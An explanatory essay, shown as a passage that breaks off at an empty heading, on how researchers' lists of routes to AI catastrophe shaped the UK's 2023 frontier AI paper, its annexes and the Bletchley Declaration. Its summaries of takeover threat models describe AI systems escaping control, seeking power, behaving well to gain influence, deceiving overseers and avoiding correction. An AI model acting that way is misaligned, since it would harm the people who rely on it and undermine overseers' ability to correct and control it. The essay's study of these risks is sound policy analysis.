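# How Researchers' Lists of AI Risks Became Official Risk Categories

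## Researchers' lists of routes to AI catastrophe

A risk catalogue is a researcher's list or classification of the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm. Each entry describes a route, which is a causal story that leads from an initial cause, such as a terrorist's plan or a badly chosen goal, to a catastrophe. Many authors call this a "pathway". Philosophers, computer scientists and political scientists have compiled such catalogues since the early 2000s, mostly about machines that nobody had yet built. In 2023 governments also started to publish lists of AI risks, and several of their headings look much like those researchers had used for years.

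"Catastrophe" has no single meaning in this literature. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls a risk catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An existential catastrophe is one in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Some catalogues deal only with existential catastrophes, while others also cover harms as ordinary as a fraudulent email.

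### The case for listing more than one route

When Sotala was writing, most discussion of AI risk described a single scenario, in which a research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) that becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. This could happen, but people who consider only this scenario will overlook others, and critics can fairly reply that a story with so many specific details is unlikely to come true as told. Sotala instead made a disjunctive argument, that A or B or C could happen and any one of them could have bad consequences. Showing that A is far-fetched would not rule out B or C.

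A measure that prevents one kind of catastrophe may not prevent another. Screening orders for synthetic DNA may stop a terrorist from making a pathogen, but it does nothing to stop companies from handing their decisions to software because it is profitable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions of the people they should serve. Even if an AGI were aligned, whoever gained control of it might use it to dominate the world. A misuse that safeguards prevented for some years could also still happen later, because systems, institutions and the people in charge all change.

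Small probabilities also add up. Suppose five routes each have a 3% chance of ending in catastrophe this century (both numbers are invented). If the routes are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one wouldn't change the odds of the others, the chance of escaping all five is 0.97⁵, or about 85.9%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 14.1%, nearly five times the chance for any single route. Blocking one route completely lowers the total only to about 11.5%.

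That total depends on the assumption of independence. The table below keeps every route at 3% and changes only the relation between them.

| Relation between the routes | Chance of catastrophe, five routes | Chance with one route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No two can both happen | 15.0% | 12.0% |
| Independent | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| All need one shared condition | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| All happen or none does | 3.0% | 3.0% |

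In the third row, the shared condition has a 10% chance of arising. If it arises, each route has an independent 30% chance of happening. Otherwise, none can happen. An all-out race between developers might be such a condition. The total risk is lower than under full independence, but blocking a single route reduces it very little, while preventing the race would eliminate it. It therefore matters in practice whether researchers list "competition" as one of five risks or as the condition behind all of them.

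Researchers recognised that the routes they listed could overlap. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, pointed out that an AI that had gathered power gradually might also find a way to make itself far more powerful, so that two of the listed scenarios would both come true. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe how a race could lead a company to economise on information security, after which one of its systems leaks and someone with malicious intent obtains it. They add that some of the catastrophes they list are incompatible with one another. These connections don't defeat the disjunctive argument, which requires only that a remedy for one route leaves others open, not that the routes are statistically independent.

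Inside a single route the arithmetic runs the opposite way. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, sets out the difference. If a disaster requires several conditions at once, its probability cannot exceed that of the least likely condition. If any one condition suffices, the probability is at least that of the likeliest. The entry's example of a conjunctive model is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what would all have to be true for misaligned AI to disempower humanity by 2070. The answer was six premises, each with a probability that takes the earlier ones as given:

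1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
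5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. The result ranged from roughly 1% to 40% when he used low or high values for the premises, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He regarded the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking systems could cause a catastrophe without all six premises holding. For example, someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He also left out every scenario in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and every form of misalignment that involves no power-seeking. The estimate therefore covers one route to catastrophe and is of little use as a measure of AI risk as a whole.

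Carlsmith warned of two biases in calculations of this kind. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final probability. A list of separate routes can lead to the opposite error, because anyone who grants each entry a few per cent out of caution can raise the total by splitting one entry into two. The number of entries is therefore poor evidence of how great the danger is, and each route needs its own argument. The EA Forum entry, which gives Nate Soares's 2022 essay *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* as the opposing example, treats both models as simplifications, since a real disaster might follow from two conditions together or from a third alone.

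### What the catalogues contain

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) how a project could build a superintelligent machine and still end in existential catastrophe. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* lists the book's three answers. In perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its goal in a way its programmers never intended. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In infrastructure profusion, it converts large parts of the accessible universe into equipment for some goal, at the cost of humanity's future. Mind crime is the mistreatment of computational processes that matter morally in themselves, such as simulated people who can suffer. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's reading guide to these pages, notes that all three failures leave humanity no second try, and that the project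 must first have gone very well, since only an extremely competent agent could fail on such a scale.

Sotala dropped the requirement of superintelligence. An AI that was mediocre at most things could still do enormous damage if it had what he calls crucial capabilities, for example in biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation. The book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) accordingly asks what an AI would need in order to become dangerous, under five headings:

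- how large a strategic advantage it gains;
- how capable it must be before it turns against people;
- where its capability comes from;
- how it becomes free to act;
- whether there is one such AI or several.

A reader can combine the chapter's headings freely into different scenarios. One combination is the familiar scenario in which an AI escapes and takes over. Another is the "gradual takeover", which doesn't require an escape. In this scenario, companies, governments and individuals voluntarily hand functions to AI systems because this is profitable, until they depend on these systems.

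Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, also doubted that catastrophe would look like a sudden coup by one machine. The essay describes two ways people could lose control. In the first, "you get what you measure", machine learning makes people better at pursuing things they can measure, such as higher profits or less reported crime, than at pursuing what they care about. Institutions come to base their decisions on the measurements, and people slowly lose the ability to correct course. In the second, training may happen to favour systems that seek influence and that behave well while that helps them gain it. A shock such as a war could then make many of them fail at once.

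*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) looked at attackers, whereas all the accounts above place much of the danger in the behaviour of the AI systems. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and had 26 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups. It covered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with an AI system, to undermine somebody else's security, and only technology that was available or plausible within five years. It divided attacks into threats to digital security (automated hacking and personalised phishing), physical security (drone swarms and sabotaged self-driving cars) and political security (surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video). It excluded mass unemployment and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, although it called such threats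 "real, important, and urgent".

A year later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) took up what that scope had excluded. Analysts, they wrote, had fallen into dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, and both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the system or the system misbehaves. Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt pressed to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such causes structural. By their test, the cause lies in the situation if the level of risk would stay about the same had a single person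 behaved differently. They offered structure as a complement to the other two perspectives, so the Uber crash can be both an accident and a structural failure.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) turned that idea into stories of extinction. They take place in "multipolar" worlds, which have several AI-enabled powers, and no single person or machine causes the extinction. Critch groups the stories by speed. In the slow one, the "production web", companies automate their management because those that refuse fall behind. They trade more and more with each other, supply people with cheap goods that make any legal complaint hard to sustain, and finally use up resources that humans need to survive. Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and the ending is the same. In the fast one,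 the "flash war", two countries promise all-out retaliation against any attack, and one detection system malfunctions. Putting humans in charge of the response does not help if the system gives them false information. Critch uses both stories to ask which process would continue no matter who performed each step. If such a process exists, aligning one AI system or shutting down one company will not stop it, and someone also has to reduce the competitive pressure.

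Hendrycks and colleagues brought most of these concerns together for a wide audience, under four headings based on the kind of cause. "Malicious use" covers intentional causes, including bioterrorism, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, propaganda, and the use of AI to concentrate power. "AI race" covers the structural cause, which is military and commercial competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe systems and hand decisions over to them. "Organizational risks" are accidental and come from leaks, thefts and a weak safety culture inside the laboratories. "Rogue AIs" covers causes internal to the technology, such as systems that exploit flawed objectives, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive their overseers.

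The same harm can thus fall under different headings in different lists. Brundage and colleagues put autonomous weapons under physical security, while Hendrycks and colleagues put them under the AI race. An AI agent that a fanatic releases counts as malicious use, even if it then behaves exactly like a rogue AI. Critch concedes that one could call the flash war an accident. The choice of heading matters because the proposed remedies tend to differ by heading. Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricted access and legal liability against malicious use, international coordination against races, and mostly technical research against rogue AIs.

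### Tracing a route into an official text

An official author who takes over a route from a catalogue can change it in four ways. The examples here are invented.

- Softening keeps the route but states it more weakly or with more qualification: "AI could permanently disempower humanity" becomes "some experts worry that future systems may be hard to oversee".
- Renaming keeps the route under a different label: "rogue AIs" becomes "loss of control", with the same causal story underneath.
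- Reclassification moves the route to another heading, or turns it from a risk into a risk factor: competition between developers loses its own entry and becomes a reason why other risks are worse.
- Omission leaves the route out altogether: the official list has no entry for mind crime.

One route can undergo several of these changes at once. Omission is the easiest change to misread, because a missing route may simply be outside the document's scope. Brundage and colleagues, for example, left out races between developers even though they considered such races urgent.

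All four descriptions apply only if the official author started from the catalogue or something derived from it. Evidence for this comes in three grades, and the catalogues' borrowings from each other illustrate them. The strongest is a citation. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues state that their pages on power-seeking draw heavily on Carlsmith, and Critch names Zwetsloot and Dafoe among his predecessors. But it matters what a citation is for, because it may support a single fact and have nothing to do with the choice of headings.

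A shared author or reviewer is weaker evidence of influence. Allan Dafoe co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with 25 others and then co-wrote the 2019 article on structure. He certainly knew the earlier text, but his involvement in both doesn't prove that a particular idea passed from one to the other.

Resemblance is the weakest evidence that one list borrowed from another. Sotala's gradual takeover and Critch's production web are much alike. In both, businesses automate for profit until nobody can afford to stop. But Critch credits the idea of a network of companies that runs without people to the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy" of 2016. The resemblance to Sotala could come from a common source, or from two people thinking about the same market forces. Two committees could easily arrive separately at a phrase as plain as "malicious use".

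The main official documents in which to look for such borrowing are, by date:

- October 2023: "Capabilities and risks from frontier AI", the UK government's discussion paper. Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day.
- 1 and 2 November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at a summit in Britain.
- May 2024: the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report.
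- January 2025: the first full edition of the Report.
- February 2026: the second full edition.

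## The UK discussion paper of October 2023

Until 2023, British governments had worried mainly about biased and opaque uses of AI, and had left existing regulators to deal with them. In a white paper that March, the government still called it premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how quickly the emphasis then changed. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed existential risk with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In June, Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety. The government also shifted the focus of its new taskforce on foundation models towards safety, under Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had warned against a race to AGI. It later renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce.

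The word "frontier" was part of a proposal to regulate only the few most capable models, which would leave most AI companies unaffected. Critics objected that such rules would centralise power and focus effort on speculative threats to national security. Ritchie and colleagues record both objections and conclude that the idea was still useful enough to catch on. Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper from which they take the term's meaning, is hardly neutral on this.

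The UK government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023; "the UK paper") on 25 October, a week before the summit. Its subtitle is "a discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". It came with two annexes, which sort the risks differently.

### Authors, reviewers and disclaimers

The UK paper has no named individual author. Its web page, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), gives a contact address at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which suggests that the paper came from there. According to the UK government's account of the taskforce, in June 2023 the department had only one researcher who specialised in frontier AI. It then brought in academics, including Yarin Gal and David Krueger. Any of these people could have helped draft the paper, but their employment doesn't show that they did.

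The reviewers, by contrast, are on record. There were eight:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the Turing Award;
- Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere;
- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton;
- William Isaac, a researcher at Google DeepMind;
- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who wrote *What failure looks like*;
- Irene Solaiman, who led policy work at the AI company Hugging Face;
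- Alexander Babuta, who directed a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute;
- John McDermid, a professor of safety engineering at York.

The group included Bengio and Christiano, who had warned of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, and Narayanan, who had criticised the attention such warnings received.

According to the acknowledgements, the paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of the panel, whose members "only provided comments for consideration". The paper does not include these comments, so readers cannot tell what the panel objected to or whether the drafters changed the text in response.

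The government was inconsistent about the first disclaimer. The paper's introduction states that "the UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed". In the government press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan declared Britain the first country to "formally summarise" the risks. Soon afterwards, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* referred readers to "the government's paper" for an account of them, so the list became the government's standard reference on the subject although no minister had adopted it as policy.

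### Risk factors and risks

In the present web version, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, the drafters move from what models can do now to what they might do later, and then to the risks. That last part doesn't open with a danger. It opens with "cross-cutting risk factors", which the drafters define as technical and societal conditions that could aggravate several particular risks. They list six:

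- Developers find it hard to make a model safe for open-ended uses, such as conversation, in which they cannot foresee every situation.
- Nobody has a dependable way to evaluate whether a model is safe.
- It may be difficult to track who has a model and what they do with it.
- Safety standards for AI are at an early stage.
- Developers may have too little incentive to invest in safety.
- A few companies may come to dominate the market.

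The paper then groups the risks under three headings. The first, societal harms, covers a degraded information environment, labour market disruption and bias. Misuse covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Loss of control covers people handing decisions to AI and AI systems taking control from people.

In the glossary's example, weak guardrails are a factor, and a cyberattack that someone carries out with the model's help is the "downstream risk". Weak guardrails hurt nobody on their own, but they make that attack and others more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that guardrails stay weak. The chance of a disastrous cyberattack is 4% if they do and 1% if developers strengthen them. For a disastrous chemical attack, the chances are 2% and 0.5%. The overall chances are then 2.5% and 1.25%, and strengthening the guardrails would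 cut both by 60%. An analyst who listed weak guardrails as a third risk with its own probability would count the same disasters twice.

Treating a cause of risk as a factor also allows it to appear under several headings. The first factor includes the difficulty of giving an AI system the goal its developers intend. This difficulty appears again under loss of control, as a reason why a system might work against people, and under societal harms, where the UK government suggests that discrimination by a biased model is "a kind of alignment problem" because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. A list with a single entry for misalignment would have had to group a biased recruitment tool with a system that resists its overseers, or leave one of them out.

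Listing conditions separately from risks works less well when a condition is itself harmful. Under market concentration, the paper mentions manipulation, surveillance and an erosion of democratic norms. These are serious harms, but the section on societal harms has no entry for concentrated power, so readers who turn straight to the list of risks will miss it.

Hendrycks and colleagues used four main headings, including one for races between developers and one for organisational failures such as leaks and thefts. The UK paper puts competition under its fifth factor and model theft under its third. This would be a reclassification if the drafters started from the earlier list, so their citations matter.

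### What the footnotes cite

None of the 279 footnotes in the UK government's paper gives a source for its three headings. The headings match the plan for the summit better than they match any catalogue of risks. According to the press release, the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control, and would also discuss the effects of integrating frontier AI into society. The drafters took their definition of frontier AI from the government's introduction to the summit, and they may well have taken the headings from the summit planning too.

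Researchers' catalogues, and related works on risk, come in lower down, mostly to support one sentence each.

| Footnote | Work | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | Hendrycks and others, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | Safe AI poses long-standing technical problems |
| 125 | Shevlane and others, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Models in use will meet situations that no test covered |
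| 148 | Dafoe on AI governance; Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman on races | A developer that alone commits to strict safety may fall behind |
| 152 | Solaiman and others on the social impact of generative AI | AI has a wide range of potential societal harms |
| 177, 188 | Two DeepMind surveys of harms from language models | Models magnify bias, with predictable risks in important decisions |
| 262 | Christiano's *What failure looks like*; Critch's essay on multipolar failure | AI may steer society against its interests though no developer intends it |
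| 269 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, chapter 7 | Many unintended goals would be easier to reach with less human control |
| 270 | Ngo on the alignment problem; Carlsmith | A system might act to reduce human control without instruction |

The discussion paper cites these works for particular causal claims but does not adopt their classifications. Footnote 262 cites the essays by Christiano and Critch, without naming either author, as "a description of what this dynamic might look like", so they serve as illustrations rather than evidence. Critch's essay ends with human extinction, which the sentence supported by the footnote does not mention. Footnote 269 cites the chapter of *Superintelligence* which argues that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to seek power. The paper does not cite the next chapter, which contains Bostrom's three failure modes, including mind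 crime. It uses Carlsmith's idea that a system might seek power, but none of his six probabilities.

Most of the works missing from the footnotes were written mainly to divide the field into categories. The missing works include Hendrycks and colleagues' *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on structural causes, everything by Sotala, and a 2023 taxonomy by Critch and Stuart Russell that sorts large-scale risks by whose actions lead to them.

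The UK paper omits *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which is surprising because misuse is one of its main headings. Shahar Avin, the omitted report's second author, also co-wrote a framework of AI risks for British policymakers, Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023). The UK paper cites this framework twice, in footnotes 183 and 187, but both citations concern bias and automated decisions. The drafters therefore knew Avin's later work, but it is unclear whether the earlier report influenced what they wrote about misuse.

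Christiano was both a reviewer and a cited author, as was everyone else on the panel except Babuta. The drafters cite Bengio on people who might give an AI system the goal of preserving itself, Hooker on unreliable methods of explaining what a model does, and Narayanan on political division. Solaiman, Isaac and McDermid also co-wrote works in the footnotes. Babuta had a less direct connection, since the framework by Janjeva and colleagues came partly from the centre that Babuta directed. Governments naturally ask people whose work they read to check a draft, but reviewers can also suggest their own work. The drafters may have invited Christiano because they knew his essay, or he may have suggested it in his comments.

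The UK government cites less support for sceptical views. Its only source for the statement that many experts consider loss of control very unlikely is an opinion article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who call in its title for a focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". The government cites the same article again in footnote 271 for doubts about whether anyone can assess such scenarios at all.

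### Two annexes with different lists

Annex A, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), is the work of the Government Office for Science. Its staff consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023, so they had begun before Sunak announced the summit. The contributors included Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis with six colleagues from Google DeepMind, as well as Avin and the reviewer McDermid. Like the UK paper, the annex carries a notice that it is not government policy. It divides future risks into eight categories:

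- new capabilities for a malicious actor;
- misapplication by someone without malice;
- poor performance at the intended task, such as biased decisions;
- unintended results when AI systems interact with one another;
- effects of interaction with society, politics and the economy;
- loss of human control over an autonomous model that then does harm;
- overreliance that people cannot later undo;
- public concern that keeps society from enjoying the benefits of AI.

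The annex then defines existential risk as human extinction or societal collapse. The UK government's scientists found too little evidence to rule it out, and reported that many experts think it very unlikely. They described three "pathways" that others had proposed. The first is misalignment, in which a capable system pursues its goal in a way that harms people and avoids correction. The second is a single point of failure, in which intense competition leaves one company's model in control of several key systems, which then fail. The third is overreliance, in which people give AI more and more control over critical systems that they do not fully understand, until they cannot do without AI.

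The annex does cite a catalogue for these pathways, but a numbering error makes it hard to find. From about note 80 onwards, each note number in the text is one higher than the number of the entry it refers to, so the sentence on UNESCO's ethics recommendation leads to an entry for the Global Partnership on AI. The notes on the pathways are numbered 115 to 117 and so refer to entries 114 to 116. Those entries are Hendrycks and colleagues' *Overview*; a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how present-day AI might contribute to existential risk; and *Paths to failure*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by Karl von Wendt and others.

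The annex's citation is better evidence of influence than anything in the main paper, because it supports the list of routes itself. If the scientists did work from the *Overview*, they changed it a good deal. Rogue AIs have a clear counterpart in misalignment, and the race between developers has become the first step of the second pathway. Malicious use is only one of several reasons why the dominant company's systems might fail, rather than a separate pathway to existential catastrophe. Because the annex cites the three works together, readers can't tell which work supplied which pathway.

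The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws partly on intelligence assessments and has no footnotes. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create new content, and looks ahead only to 2025. It groups the risks into three overlapping domains: digital, political and societal, and physical. The government expected digital risks, such as cybercrime, to be the most likely and the most damaging. The paper excludes military uses. It also has no category for loss of control, which is less surprising given the short horizon.

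Brundage and colleagues had sorted attacks into almost the same three domains in 2018. Annex B does not cite them, so the similarity does not establish that it drew on their work. Its scope also differs, because it covers accidents, such as a failure of AI in critical infrastructure, as well as deliberate attacks.

The same harm can therefore belong in three different places, depending on which part of the publication one opens.

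| Harm | UK paper | Annex A | Annex B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist gets help with a chemical weapon | Misuse | New capabilities for a malicious actor | Weapon instruction |
| A biased system makes official decisions | Societal harms | Poor performance | Insecure use and misuse |
| People depend on AI that they cannot remove | Loss of control | Overreliance | Partly under insecure use and misuse |
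| An AI system acts against human control | Loss of control | Loss of human control | No entry |
| The public turns against AI | Introduction only | Public concern | Conclusion only |

At least one judgement also changed between Annex B and the main paper. Annex B states that generative AI will "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. It reproduces the fixed scale that British intelligence analysts use for such phrases, on which "almost certain" means a probability of 95% to 100%. The main paper cites Annex B for the same judgement but applies it to frontier AI and leaves out the scale. Generative and frontier AI overlapped heavily in 2023, so the change of term may have made little practical difference. But people who read only the main paper would not know that "almost certainly" had a numerical meaning.

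### Loss of trust as the "overarching risk"

The last row of the table comes from the introduction to the UK paper. The paper describes many risks, but it calls the overarching one "a loss of trust in and trustworthiness of this technology", which it says would "permanently deny us and future generations its transformative positive benefits". On this view, the overarching risk is that people will fail to benefit from AI.

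The sentence joins trust, which is an attitude of the public, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the systems. People can distrust a reliable system or trust an unreliable one. In a survey cited later in the paper, 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that its answers were always factually correct. The paper gives such overconfidence as one reason why society might hand over control to misaligned systems. Increasing public trust without making the systems more trustworthy would increase that risk.

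On a charitable reading, "overarching" means a consequence that the other risks share, though this fits loss of control poorly. A biased hiring system, a wave of fraud or a major accident could each turn the public against AI, including uses that would have saved lives. But if people had permanently lost control of their future to machines, missing AI's benefits would be a minor harm by comparison. The words "permanently" and "future generations" also recall the idea of an existential catastrophe, except that here humanity would lose its potential through too little AI.

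The claim has no footnote or section of its own, and the conclusion does not return to it. It seems to have served more to introduce the list than to organise it. However, Annex A makes the same concern the eighth category, and the conclusion of Annex B warns that "disproportionate public anxiety" could put some benefits out of reach. Sunak's government was promoting Britain as an "AI superpower" at the time. If the worst outcome was that the country would miss the benefits, research into the dangers was part of that effort.

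### Reception

Sunak presented the paper in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. He argued that developers should not be left to mark their own homework, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate". The magazine of the Institution of Engineering and Technology reported the speech together with the paper's three headings. Other trade publications paid more attention to Annex B. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* opened with cyberattacks and the possibility that terrorists might use AI to plan biological or chemical attacks. Decision Marketing's *Govt paints grim picture of future as AI Summit looms* treated the annex as the study itself and reported that AI could bring more fraud and scams within two years, though it mentioned that the document was not official policy. The government had encouraged this emphasis by advertising the use of intelligence assessments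 in the first line under its press release's headline.

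## The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government had chosen the summit's subject before it published its list of risks. In September 2023, its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* named two areas of focus. One was misuse, such as using AI in a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was "loss of control risks" posed by advanced AI, which people would want to act in line with "our values and intentions". The government wrote that it did not mean to minimise wider social risks such as misinformation, discrimination and mass automation, but thought that national governments and existing international processes could best handle them. It mentioned the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

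This division of labour suited some countries better than others. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, lists nine countries at the summit that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. These governments could help write a statement on frontier AI, but they had little say in most of the forums to which Britain had assigned discrimination and job losses.

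### From draft to final text

Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representatives for the summit, started talks with other countries that month. On 19 October, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted a draft communiqué dated 16 October that Bloomberg had seen. The National's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) has the same sentences but relied on Bloomberg, so the two articles count as one source. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the final text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined them a year later.

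| | Introduction, September | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "Loss of control risks" | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Rank of misuse and control | The summit's two areas of focus | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
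| Severity | "significant harm, including the loss of life" (misuse only) | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Source of the harm | "most potentially dangerous capabilities" | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |

The described severity of the harm hardly changed after the draft. "Significant" became "serious", which is no weaker, and "catastrophic" stayed in. The wording on control changed far more. The draft described a system seeking to gain influence while people lost it, but the final text mentions only "issues" of control. The governments also stopped ranking misuse and control above other frontier risks.

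The word "dangerous" appears four times in the published extracts from the draft and the papers circulated with it, but not in the Declaration. In a press release issued the same day, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government still described the capabilities in question as "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous", where the Declaration has "potentially harmful". Perhaps the press office worked from an earlier version, or saw no difference between the two words.

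The deleted phrase about influence nearly matches a line in the UK paper, quoted by the news site Rappler, about future systems that may "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The same government produced both texts within nine days, so one very likely borrowed from the other. Since the UK paper cites Carlsmith on this point, the power-seeking route passed from a researcher's report into the UK paper and the draft communiqué, then was dropped between 16 October and 1 November.

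Foreign delegations probably made little use of the UK paper itself. According to Milligan and Deutsch, officials hoped to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October, the day the paper came out. If they did, other governments would have needed to see the paper in advance to draw on it.

### The frontier paragraph

A single paragraph of the Declaration describes the dangers of frontier AI. It opens with a slightly wider definition than the one from September. In September, frontier AI meant only general-purpose models, though the summit would also consider some narrow systems, which do one specific task. The governments included both in the Declaration's definition, as long as the narrow system could have "capabilities that cause harm", so a program that only designs proteins might qualify.

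The paragraph then gives two sources of risk, "potential intentional misuse" and the "unintended issues of control". The second phrase is vague in ways that matter:

- "Issues" has replaced "loss". A chatbot that ignores an instruction is an issue of control, and so is a system that permanently disempowers humanity.
- "Human intent" has replaced "our values and intentions". A system that helps a dictator to stay in power is aligned with human intent, though not with values that most people share.
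- The mention of alignment leaves out half of what the UK paper had put under loss of control, which was people handing decisions to AI. A company might come to depend completely on a hiring system that does exactly what its managers intend.

One reason for these issues, according to the governments, is that people do not fully understand the capabilities of frontier models and so find them hard to predict. The governments are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about cases in which frontier AI may "amplify risks such as disinformation". In September, British officials had listed misinformation among the social risks that other forums should handle, whereas the UK paper put disinformation, its deliberate form, under misuse. The Declaration gives disinformation a higher status by including it in the paragraph on frontier AI. It does not mention chemical weapons,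 which the UK paper grouped with biological ones, although the words "such as" leave room for them.

The Declaration then warns of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which covers failures of control as well as attacks. The governments set no threshold for "catastrophic", unlike Sotala, who had set it at ten million deaths. They also did not explain how misuse or an issue of control would lead to catastrophic harm, whereas Carlsmith needed six premises to get from the first capable systems to a catastrophe.

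The Declaration also doesn't mention competition between developers. The closest it comes is "the acceleration of investment in technology", which the governments give as a reason for urgency. It calls for remedies to some of the UK paper's other risk factors, such as evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, but omits market concentration.

Because "issues of control" was vague, a government that feared rogue AI and one that thought the idea was science fiction could both accept the phrase without endorsing a particular scenario. The vagueness also makes the Declaration's sources hard to trace. The text has no footnotes, so the sentence its drafters deleted is the best evidence of what they had read.

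### Everyday harms and national categories

The Declaration covers everyday harms in a separate paragraph, before the one on frontier AI. Most of that paragraph lists things to protect or promote, including human rights, fairness, accountability, privacy and "bias mitigation". The governments also mention deceptive content, and call all these issues "critically important". The UK paper had described discrimination by biased systems as a harm, but the Declaration mainly lists what would prevent it. The UK paper also included labour market disruption among its societal harms, and the September list included mass automation. The Declaration mentions employment only as a field in which people already use AI, and omits the risk of job losses.

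The two paragraphs also lead to different kinds of action. For everyday harms, the governments welcome the efforts of existing forums, as Britain had proposed in September. The agenda near the end of the Declaration, which includes shared research and risk-based policies, covers only "frontier AI risk".

The governments also declined to adopt a common list of risks. They agreed that a proportionate approach could include "classifications and categorisations of risk" suited to national circumstances and laws. This left the European Union free to continue with its AI Act, then still under negotiation, which sorts uses of AI by degree of risk. The agenda for frontier risk contains the same reservation, that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", so governments also kept their freedom to classify frontier risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the UK Summit* (2023), slightly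 overstates the division when he reads the passage on classification as setting up two regimes, with each country setting its own policy on ordinary AI and all of them cooperating on frontier AI.

### Negotiating positions

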